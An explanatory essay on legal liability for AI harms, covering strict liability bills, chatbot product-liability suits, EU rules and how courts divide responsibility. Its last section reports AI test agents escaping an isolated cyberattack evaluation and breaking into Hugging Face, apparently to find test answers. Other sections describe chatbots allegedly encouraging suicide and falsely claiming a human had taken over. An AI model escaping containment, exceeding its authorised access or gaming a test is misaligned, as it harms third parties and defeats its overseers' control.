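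Weil told Filan in the interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that judges rather than juries would decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. A ruling from a state's highest court could therefore settle the question for that state. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI companies under current law, at least if judges see AI as socially useful. Van der Merwe and colleagues likewise say courts are quite hesitant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities. Calo's prediction seems right for most AI harms, though a serious accident might change judges' minds. Even then, developers would learn of the new rule only after the harm, whereas a legislature could announce it in advance.

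Legislatures would still have to decide which AI activities to include under strict liability. Ramakrishnan accepts that writing emails quickly is not abnormally dangerous and that designing new pathogens is. But he sees no clear boundary between a model that can attack a power grid on its own, one that finds weaknesses in complex software and one that finds them in simple software. Judging how dangerous each ability is, and whether its benefits justify the danger, would raise the same questions that courts already ask in negligence cases.

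### The ARCH Act

The Future of Life Institute's model bill draws the line by the size of the harm instead. The institute published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, in July 2026 for state legislatures to adopt. It would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, so judges would not have to decide whether the activity was common. Developers would be strictly liable if a model caused any of the following:

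- at least 100 deaths;
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion of property damage.

Deaths, injuries and property damage over 12 months all count toward the threshold, whether or not they come from a single event. The bill covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, though each state could choose a different figure. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model had acted on its own.

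*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims cannot prove negligence when only a few companies have access to the evidence about design, training and safety. It also objects to contracts through which developers pass liability to smaller businesses that can't test or repair the models. The bill would cancel any clause that makes another company cover a developer's liability under the Act. Read literally, the bill would also cancel the developer's liability insurance, because an insurer is another company that promises to cover the developer's losses. A legislature that adopts the bill should add an exception for insurers.

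Frontier developers that contributed to the same harmful model would be jointly and severally liable. Suppose one company trained the original model, another modified it, and a court finds them 70 and 30 percent responsible for $1.5 billion of harm. The victims could collect the full amount from the second company, which would then have to recover $1.05 billion from the first. Liability can also extend to a company whose model was used for distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's outputs. A developer could therefore face a claim over a rival's model that was distilled from its own without permission, unless a court found the connection too remote.

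Under the bill, developers that publish a model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes during the following five years, including those caused by modified versions. It is unclear whether this rule adds to their liability or limits it. The bill's general rule covers all catastrophic harm from a frontier model and has no time limit. If the five-year rule replaces the general rule for published weights, developers would be less liable for published models, which they can never recall, than for models they can switch off.

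The bill exempts independent deployers, cloud providers, distributors, ordinary users and universities, though victims could still sue them under other laws. In 2023 the institute wanted developers and deployers to share strict liability for a much wider range of harm. The bill is simpler for victims and reassures small businesses. But the bill itself would give a deployer no extra reason to be careful, even if it put a model in charge of something dangerous.

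### A harm just below the threshold

Suppose an AI agent causes $990 million of damage to machines at thousands of small factories, without killing or injuring anyone or disrupting critical infrastructure. The ARCH Act would not apply. The factories could still sue for negligence, since the bill preserves existing claims, but they would need the evidence that the institute says victims cannot get. A developer that had taken reasonable care would owe them nothing, but if the damage were $20 million greater, the same developer would owe the full $1.01 billion.

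This jump could distort spending on safety. Suppose the accident has a 1 percent chance of happening and the developer has already taken reasonable care. A precaution that reduced the harm from $1.01 billion to $990 million would save the developer $10.1 million in expected damages but prevent only $200,000 of expected harm. A precaution that prevented a $990 million accident would save the developer nothing, even though it would prevent $9.9 million of expected harm.

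Adding up harm over 12 months creates a different problem. If a developer's models cause 60 deaths in March and 45 in October, the total passes 100 and strict liability applies to all of them. The families of the first 60 victims could not know this in March, and some might accept small settlements before the later deaths. They would at least have six years to sue. A widely used chatbot could also reach the threshold through suicides spread over a year, rather than a sudden disaster, if courts found that it had caused them.

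The bill's $1 billion threshold applies to damage to property, which may exclude lost sales, so an attack that halted online trade for a week could cost several billion dollars without reaching it. Lawyers would then argue about whether online shops count as critical infrastructure, for which the bill sets no minimum loss.

A legislature could remove the jump by making developers strictly liable only for damage above the threshold. The developer in the factory example would then owe $10 million for $1.01 billion of damage, and its liability would rise gradually from there. But victims would bear the first $1 billion of damage unless they could prove negligence. Lowering the threshold would help more victims, but it would also cover more everyday accidents that have little to do with what makes frontier models unusually dangerous.

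## Defective products: applying product law to AI

The ARCH Act would apply only to catastrophes. For ordinary injuries, the law already has product liability, a form of strict liability that doesn't depend on how dangerous an activity is. It requires makers and sellers to pay for the harm their defective products cause. Many people now suing AI developers over chatbots rely on it, so courts have to decide whether a language model is a product and what would make one defective.

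### Three kinds of defect

The American Law Institute's Restatement on product liability (1998) divides defects into three kinds:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in one bottle of cola. The maker is liable however carefully it ran the factory.
- A design defect is a danger in the plan itself, so every unit has it.
- A warning defect is the lack of instructions or warnings that would have made the product reasonably safe.

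The manufacturing defect category is the hardest to apply to a language model. A model calculates the probability of each possible next piece of text and usually chooses partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer one time and a dangerous answer another. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply in one of every 10,000 conversations about suicide. A plaintiff could compare that reply to a cracked bottle, because the developer wanted every reply to be safe and may have published rules forbidding this one. The developer would answer that nothing went wrong in production, since every copy of the model carries the same risk.

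The developer has the better argument. If breaking the developer's published rules were enough to prove a manufacturing defect, developers could reduce their liability by publishing vaguer rules. A clearer example of a manufacturing defect would be a damaged copy of the model on one server.

Product liability claims can also rest on inadequate warnings. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes doesn't warn parents that its safeguards may weaken in a long conversation, a problem OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025. But American law generally requires makers to warn only about dangers they knew or should have known about, so these claims resemble negligence claims.

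### Two tests for a dangerous design

Most of the chatbot claims concern design. Under one test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable harm and the product was unsafe without it. This is close to Hand's comparison of costs and benefits, except that the jury judges the product instead of the company's conduct.

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a year with people who mention suicide, and it gives a dangerous reply in 100 of them. A second model that checks each reply would cut that number to 20 but would also wrongly interrupt 5,000 harmless conversations. A jury can't tell from one transcript whether leaving out the checker was unreasonable. It needs the error rates, which usually only the developer has.

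The victim must also show that the checker would probably have prevented her own injury. It stops 80 percent of dangerous replies, which is more than half. An expert could make a better estimate by rerunning her conversation thousands of times with and without the checker. But developers retire old models, so a court might first have to order the company to keep a copy of the one she used.

Under the other test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. A jury needs no expert to decide that a chatbot shouldn't encourage a child's suicide, but it would find it harder to say how often an ordinary person expects a chatbot to miss a rare drug interaction. Expectations also fall as people learn that models make mistakes, so a developer could make this test easier to pass by publicizing its model's faults.

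California lets victims use either test. Its supreme court ruled in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) that once a victim shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This rule would help people harmed by AI a good deal, because the developer holds the evidence. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the court limited the consumer test to cases where people know from everyday experience how safe a product should be.

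### Why courts did not treat software as a product

The Restatement defines a product mainly as tangible property sold for use or consumption. Software is intangible, and companies usually license it or provide it as a service. Courts have also hesitated to hold publishers strictly liable for ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on a mushroom encyclopedia ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court ruled that the information in the book was not a product, though it suggested that software might be different.

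A chatbot resembles both books and software, because it is a program that produces words. In recent rulings, courts have separated how an app works from what it communicates. In 2022 a Florida trial court treated the ride-hailing app Lyft as a product in a suit by someone a Lyft driver had hit. The plaintiff blamed the collision on the app distracting the driver, rather than on any idea the app expressed.

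### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The first important chatbot ruling used the same distinction. Character.AI is an app on which people create and talk to fictional characters. Megan Garcia sued its owner and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai’s assets* (2026), the suit alleged that he felt he had fallen in love with a character, and that the company neither told his mother nor offered help when he expressed suicidal thoughts.

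The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* recounts the company's argument that its app was software rather than a tangible good. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida rejected that argument and let the product claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as Garcia's complaints that it didn't confirm users' ages, gave its characters human mannerisms and offered no way to exclude indecent content. She didn't extend product liability to ideas or expressions within the app. She also let claims against Google proceed, because Garcia alleged that it had contributed technology and computing power.

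At that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so this one did not find the app defective. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling. No jury decided the claim and no appeals court reviewed it, because Character.AI and Google agreed in principle in January to settle this and other families' suits (Fortune, 2026).

Character.AI's owner has since filed for bankruptcy in Delaware, on October 12, 2026, according to a court notice reproduced in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, which generally means that people with claims must seek payment from the bankrupt company's money rather than from the buyer. The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) lists two winning bidders. Smirks and Pangs, a new company, would buy the app for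 more than $32 million, and Disney would pay $20 million, mainly for a licence to use the technology. Smirks and Pangs would pay $24.7 million of its price in cash, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. The court will consider both sales on December 7 and 8.

Eric Goldman, a law professor, had warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that rulings like Garcia's might give plaintiffs false hope or let their lawyers "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". Character.AI's bankruptcy is only weak evidence for the second outcome. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month because of the cost of computing power and staff. States had also sued it. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that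 Pennsylvania sued over a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist.

### The suits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) makes claims about ChatGPT's design and warnings under both strict liability and negligence. The negligence claims could survive even if a court decides that ChatGPT is not a product.

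Other families sued after the Raines. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court is handling 12 suits together, and that at least five, including the Raines', concern deaths. Four of those five also allege that OpenAI broke a California criminal law against deliberately helping or encouraging suicide. If the families prove this, they would have strong evidence of negligence without needing either design test.

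The suit over the death of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin shows that a chatbot's design and its words can overlap. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), his parents allege that ChatGPT praised his preparations for suicide and falsely told him that a human was taking over the conversation. The false handoff looks like a faulty safety feature, but the praise is harder to separate from what the chatbot expressed.

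OpenAI denies that product law applies. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the company called ChatGPT a "software based service" in these cases. The article lists the question as unsettled. Grouping the suits lets one judge manage them but doesn't decide any of them.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, accusing it of marketing ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children at risk (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). Consumer protection law lets plaintiffs challenge the same design without proving that ChatGPT is a product. Two days later, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more private suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

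### *St. Clair v. xAI*

The writer Ashley St. Clair sued Elon Musk's company xAI in New York in January 2026. She alleges that, when users of the social network X asked, its chatbot, Grok, made sexualised images of her, including one based on a photo of her at 14. The Independent's *Ashley St. Clair sues Elon Musk’s xAI over explicit photos* reports nine claims, including negligence, a design defect and a manufacturing defect.

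Her manufacturing defect claim looks weak, because Grok apparently did what users asked. Her design defect claim is stronger. The day before she sued, X announced that Grok would no longer edit photos to show real people in revealing clothing where that is illegal, according to The Independent's *Mother of Elon Musk's child sues his AI company*. American courts usually don't accept a later repair as proof of a defect, but she could use the change to show that a safer design was feasible if xAI disputes that.

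New York law may still block St. Clair's product liability claim. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* explains that a federal judge there ruled, in a case about online gambling, that such claims require a physical injury. St. Clair describes humiliation and mental distress. Her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress would avoid this problem, but it requires proof of much worse conduct than designing a defective product.

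For now the parties are arguing about where she may sue. xAI moved her case to federal court and sued her in Texas, saying its user agreement required her to sue there. On October 20, a Texas judge refused to dismiss xAI's suit (Clough, 2026, *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit*). But a California judge refused to pause a proposed class action by other women over Grok's images or move it to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*).

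### Section 230 and free speech

Internet companies have long relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996). It stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user defames a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour generally can't make Facebook pay damages.

Courts have begun to let plaintiffs avoid this defence by suing over design. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman's mental health. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications*, reports that she sued over features such as endless scrolling and beauty filters rather than other users' posts. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* quotes the judge's finding of "substantial evidence" that Instagram's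 design harmed her regardless of the content. Meta says it expects an appeals court to overturn the ruling.

Chatbot developers have a weaker Section 230 defence than Meta, because the model writes the reply itself. The National Law Review considers the defence highly unlikely to succeed. Grok is a closer case, since users supplied the photos and the requests, but Grok still made the new images.

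The free-speech defence is more serious. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protects its users' right to receive what the chatbot writes. The judge in *Garcia* agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she declined to hold at that stage that the output was speech. The company had compared its chatbot with video games and social media without explaining why words a language model puts together express anything. Another company could make that argument better, for example by saying that its employees chose the values and tone the model learned.

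Separating design from content works well for a missing age check, but less well when the alleged defect is the model's tendency to flatter or agree with users, because a safer design would produce different words. Courts will probably have to decide how far the Constitution protects the model's words. Even if it does protect them, developers could still face some liability, as speakers do for defamation and fraud.

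### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle whether AI is a product. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), S. 2937, in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law and make developers liable on any of four grounds:

| Ground | What the victim must prove, besides harm | Can the developer defend itself by proving it took care? |
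|---|---|---|
| Design | The developer didn't take reasonable care in designing the system | Yes |
| Warnings | The developer didn't take reasonable care in giving warnings or instructions | Yes |
| Express warranty | The system didn't match a factual promise | No |
| Dangerous defect | The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous in a foreseeable use or misuse | No |

On the first ground, victims must also identify a reasonable alternative design, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill doesn't clearly state whether they also need one on the fourth ground, strict liability. If they don't, they would have little reason to use the first ground. Developers would argue that victims do need one, because the bill's section on alternative designs also refers to "unreasonably dangerous" products. Congress should settle this before passing the bill, since much of the difference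 between strict liability and negligence depends on it.

The bill's definition of design includes unexpected skills and behaviour, so a developer couldn't argue that a dangerous ability wasn't part of the design just because nobody planned it.

Victims making a design claim could sometimes win without identifying the exact defect. A court could infer a defect if defects ordinarily cause that kind of accident and other causes don't fully explain this one. The inference would be easy if an AI assistant deleted all of a user's files when she asked it to rename one. A defect would be harder to infer after a suicide, which can have many causes.

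A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified or intentionally misused the system. Otherwise the court would dismiss the deployer from the case, as long as the developer was also a defendant and could pay. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer might have to pay in its place and then try to recover the money, according to the sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. This would give a company a reason to check a developer's finances before using its model.

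The bill would void contract terms that waive victims' rights, rule out a court or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability. A clause like xAI's, which requires users to sue in Texas, would probably be unenforceable against claims brought under the bill.

The bill would also apply to harm that happened before it became law, if the victim sued afterwards. This could compensate people whom existing law leaves out. But it can't make past decisions safer, and developers would object that they couldn't have priced in or insured against a liability that didn't yet exist.

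The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and has not become law. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, as Durbin retires, so supporters would have to reintroduce it.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for states, is narrower in that it covers only frontier models and leaves the basic definition of a defect to each state's existing law. It adds factors for courts to consider, such as whether people could realistically stop the model and how well the developer tested it. It covers only harm that occurs after the law takes effect, but this includes harm from older models, so developers have a reason to fix models still in use. Developers would have to keep test results and logs for six years, and a court could hold missing records against them. The bill doesn't clearly require them to keep the model itself, which an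 expert would need to rerun a victim's conversation.

### Europe's revised directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly treats software as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The directive replaces rules from 1985 and covers products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity. Models already on the market before that date stay under the old rules unless an update, or the model's own continued learning, changes them substantially.

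A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This is a version of the consumer expectations test, but it depends on what the public may reasonably expect, so a developer can't avoid liability by telling customers to expect very little. Courts must consider, among other things, how the product's ability to keep learning affects its safety.

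The directive deals with the problem of evidence in two steps. If a victim presents enough facts to make a claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting its trade secrets. The court must then presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The victim shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm.
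- The victim shows that an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the harm.

If a product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused it. If a case is so technically complex that proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the victim need only show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The company can rebut each of these presumptions. Someone harmed by a chatbot therefore wouldn't have to explain what happened inside the model, which even its developer may not understand.

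Companies keep several defences. A developer isn't liable if it shows that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the product, unless the defect came from an update, or the lack of a safety update, under its control. It can also argue that the best scientific knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect. This defence could be valuable to AI developers, since researchers often discover what a model can do only after its release. However, the relevant period continues as long as the developer controls the model, so a developer that learns of a danger in a model on its own servers can't rely on what it knew at launch. Countries may also restrict the defence. Finland and Luxembourg refused it under the 1985 rules.

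It is unclear whether the directive covers bad advice, because its preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product, even though it had printed advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes and one reader had suffered a toxic reaction. If a chatbot gave the same advice, the developer would argue that it was information, and the victim would argue that the software had malfunctioned. The victim's argument seems stronger because the chatbot generates its advice, but no court has yet confirmed this under the new directive.

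The 27 member states must write the directive into national law by December 9. Germany's cabinet, for example, approved its draft law in December 2025. The EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, lists the national laws each country has reported to the EU. In a country that misses the deadline, victims generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, but courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can.

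### The directive that the Commission withdrew

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped people suing for negligence or other fault under national law, including for harms that product liability does not cover, such as discrimination.

Suppose a company uses an AI system to screen job applications and ignores its legal duty to have someone supervise it. The system rejects a qualified applicant. She may be able to prove that the company broke its duty, but not that supervision would have changed the decision. The proposal would have let a court presume that the company's fault had influenced the system if this was reasonably likely. The applicant would still have had to show that the rejection caused her loss. The proposal would also have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

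The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it withdrew it later that year. Critics of the proposal had argued that the revised product directive and the AI Act made it unnecessary. They were right about many physical injuries but not about the job applicant, whose claim now depends on her own country's rules. Axel Voss, who led work on the proposal in the European Parliament, opposed the withdrawal.

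### Bystanders and purely financial losses

Product law developed mainly to protect buyers and users, but AI can also harm people who never used it. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that both estates are suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT fed his delusions and confirmed his belief that his mother was spying on him. In April 2026, a federal judge let his estate's suit continue alongside hers, because a design that encourages suicide doesn't necessarily encourage violence against others.

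The main obstacle is probably showing that a defect caused the death, since another person chose to kill. Courts often treat a deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation, unless the maker could have foreseen it. It probably matters less that Adams bought nothing, because American courts extended strict product liability to bystanders decades ago. Florida's supreme court did so in 1976, in a case about a woman killed by a reversing road grader.

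That question is now before a federal court in Florida, where three suits allege that ChatGPT contributed to a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The first argument is strongest where a killer could easily have found the same facts elsewhere, because a safer chatbot wouldn't have stopped him. It is weaker in Adams's case, where the alleged danger was that the chatbot encouraged a delusion over many conversations.

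Purely financial loss fits product law even less well. If a freelance designer loses $40,000 because her AI bookkeeping agent pays a forged invoice, American product law, like negligence law, usually gives her no claim. Courts expect her to rely on her contract with the supplier, which may limit the supplier's liability to a few months' fees. Someone without a contract has even less protection. If the agent also failed to pay a print shop the designer had hired, the shop would probably have no claim against the agent's developer.

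| Law or bill | Injured bystander | Purely financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary American product law | Usually covered | Usually not covered |
| AI LEAD Act | Covered | Covered for individuals |
| *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* | Depends on state law | Depends on state law |
| EU directive | Covered | Not covered |

Courts have reason to be cautious about financial losses, which can spread much further than injuries. If a fault in a popular AI assistant cost two million people $50 each in one afternoon, the developer could owe $100 million. But such losses are likely to be among the most common harms from AI agents, so excluding them leaves a large gap in liability.

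The AI LEAD Act would go furthest by counting financial injury as harm. However, its list of who may sue includes individuals and attorneys general but not companies, despite its section on "harm to business or consumer." The freelance designer could recover her $40,000, but a design company that lost the same sum in the same way probably could not.

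## Dividing responsibility among developers, deployers and users

Even when the law covers a loss, the victim has to sue the right defendant. An AI agent's mistake usually has several causes, because one company trained the model, another built a product with it, and someone else gave it a task. Courts rely largely on the rules of causation to decide who must pay.

### Two tests of causation

Suppose a software company uses a developer's model to build an agent that manages appointments at medical clinics. To make the agent faster, the company removes the step where a person approves cancellations. A receptionist tells the agent to clear a surgeon's Friday, and the agent cancels an urgent operation without telling anyone. The delay costs the patient $100,000 in extra treatment and lost wages.

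The patient must first prove cause in fact, meaning that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. She could probably prove this against everyone involved. The operation would have gone ahead if the developer had trained the model to check before cancelling urgent care, if the software company had kept the approval step, or if the receptionist had read the list of patients. But the surgeon's decision to take Friday off is also a cause in fact, so the test is far too broad to decide liability by itself.

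She must also prove proximate cause, which limits liability to harms connected closely enough to what the defendant did wrong. Courts mostly ask whether the harm was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have recognised it as a risk. Delayed treatment is a foreseeable result of letting an agent cancel operations unsupervised. If the patient's brother drives to the clinic to complain and hits a cyclist, the cancellation is a cause in fact of the cyclist's injury but not a proximate cause.

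A defendant can be liable without having been able to foresee exactly how a harm came about, as long as the general kind of harm was foreseeable. This helps people harmed by AI, since nobody can predict everything a model will do. But the result depends heavily on how a court describes the harm. Anyone could foresee that an agent might cancel an important appointment, but hardly anyone would foresee that it would read "clear Friday" as permission to ignore a note marked urgent.

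### Events between the decision and the harm

Defendants often blame something that happened after their own decision. If a court agrees that the later event relieves them of liability, lawyers call it a superseding cause.

Someone else's wrongdoing doesn't always relieve a defendant of liability. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered money to the first listener to find a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers racing to reach him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court held the station liable because its contest had created the risk of reckless driving.

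A developer could be liable for a user's crime on similar reasoning. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) describes a suit by a woman whose ex-boyfriend allegedly used ChatGPT to write false psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family and clients. She alleges that he could not otherwise have produced so many convincing documents so quickly. If so, ChatGPT was a cause in fact of the harm those documents did, even if he might have harassed her in other ways without it. Foreseeability is easier to prove if the developer knew about the particular user. British Columbia is suing OpenAI over a school shooting and alleges that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). The province would still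 have to show that a report would have prevented the shooting.

A deployer's changes to a product can protect its developer from liability. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court ruled that the machine's maker was not liable for the design, despite evidence that it knew about the hole. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), the same court ruled that a maker may still have to warn customers about the danger of removing a guard.

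The developer of the clinics' model would compare the missing approval step to the hole in the gate. The comparison is good if the developer supplied the step and the software company had to disable it, but poor if the developer offered a switch for turning approvals off, because using the switch does not alter the product.

Developers have a much weaker argument when they blame the AI system itself. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, explains that American law generally treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Stanford paper that reaches the same conclusion about agents.

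California put this principle into law with AB 316, which took effect in January 2026. The statute, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm".

AB 316 only stops defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and they can still blame each other. In the clinic case, the developer could blame the software company, which could blame the receptionist. A developer could also argue that no reasonable person would have expected the model to act as it did. That argument is very close to the one AB 316 bars, and courts will have to decide how to distinguish them.

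### Sharing the cost

Suppose a jury finds the developer 60 percent responsible for the patient's $100,000 loss, the software company 20 percent, and the clinic, as the receptionist's employer, 20 percent. If all three can pay, they end up paying $60,000, $20,000 and $20,000.

The choice of rule becomes important when one of them can't pay. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, whichever defendant pays the patient in full can then demand the others' shares, a right called contribution. If the software company is bankrupt and the patient collects from the developer, the results are:

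| Rule | Developer's final cost | Clinic's final cost | Patient's unpaid loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $60,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Joint and several liability; the missing share stays with whoever paid | $80,000 | $20,000 | 0 |
| Joint and several liability; the others divide the missing share by fault | $75,000 | $25,000 | 0 |

American states differ on how to divide liability among defendants. California uses joint and several liability for financial losses such as medical bills, but makes each defendant pay only its own share of compensation for pain and suffering. A draft federal bill that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would apply joint and several liability where a developer and a deployer both contributed to a harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

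The usual objection is that a defendant can end up paying for someone else's mistake. Under the second rule in the table, the patient could have collected from the clinic instead, which would have cost the clinic $40,000 even though it bore only 20 percent of the fault. But a developer that might have to pay for its customers' mistakes has a reason to check that they are competent and insured. It might also refuse to serve small companies, even careful ones.

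Juries have no formula for dividing fault. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi suggested putting the cost of an accident on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Lior, the law professor at Drexel, told Axios that frontier developers are often in the best position to bear primary responsibility, but that companies that host or deploy a model may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. Calabresi's test may place the cost on the software company in the clinic case, since keeping the approval step would have cost it very little.

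### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents escaped a test environment meant to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. According to a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, about 700 agents took part (cited in Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

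International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents were looking for the answers to their test. The agents were active inside the company's systems for about two and a half days and accessed no customer content except five datasets.

OpenAI was the party that could have prevented this incident at the lowest cost. The agents exploited two flaws in Hugging Face's software, but they also targeted other organisations, and isolating one test properly costs far less than securing every website the agents might reach. The main model involved was running with reduced safeguards. That may have been a sensible way to measure what it could do, but it made isolation and close monitoring more important.

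Foreseeability is also easier to prove here than in most AI cases. The test measured the ability to break into computers, so a break-in was the risk that made isolation necessary. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that agents had escaped, and points out that the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

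Hugging Face has the clearest claim for compensation. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims of hacking sue if they lost at least $5,000, but they must prove the access was intentional, which is hard if OpenAI didn't know what its agents were doing. Hugging Face could sue for negligence instead. OpenAI would probably answer that the cost of investigating the attack was a purely financial loss, and that Hugging Face's own flaws contributed to the loss. If Hugging Face had lost $1 million and a jury found it 10 percent at fault, it would recover $900,000.

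Hugging Face has not joined the lawsuits so far, and it worked with OpenAI on the response. This may make business sense, since its platform depends on AI developers. But liability deters a company less when the victim with the best claim doesn't want to sue.

The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI on September 29 under California's computer crime and unfair competition laws. AB 316 prevents OpenAI from blaming the agents, but LASST must still prove that OpenAI "knowingly" caused them to enter Hugging Face's systems, as the computer crime law requires.

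LASST must also show that the hack harmed LASST. It says it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), California's supreme court accepted diverted staff time as enough for an organisation to sue under the state's unfair competition law. Private plaintiffs can't win damages under that law, so LASST is asking for a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

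States have more power. City & State PA (2026) reports that more than a dozen attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, and that 15 states publicly demanded more transparency. Florida's attorney general has cited the hack in his case against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He wants a court to stop the company from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*.

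California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares. The state doesn't have to prove that it lost money. It wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also wants each of two OpenAI entities to pay a penalty of $2,500 per violation. The total would be $400,000 if the court counted each of the roughly 80 incidents California alleges as one violation, but it could be far larger if the court counted every customer whom OpenAI had misled about safety.

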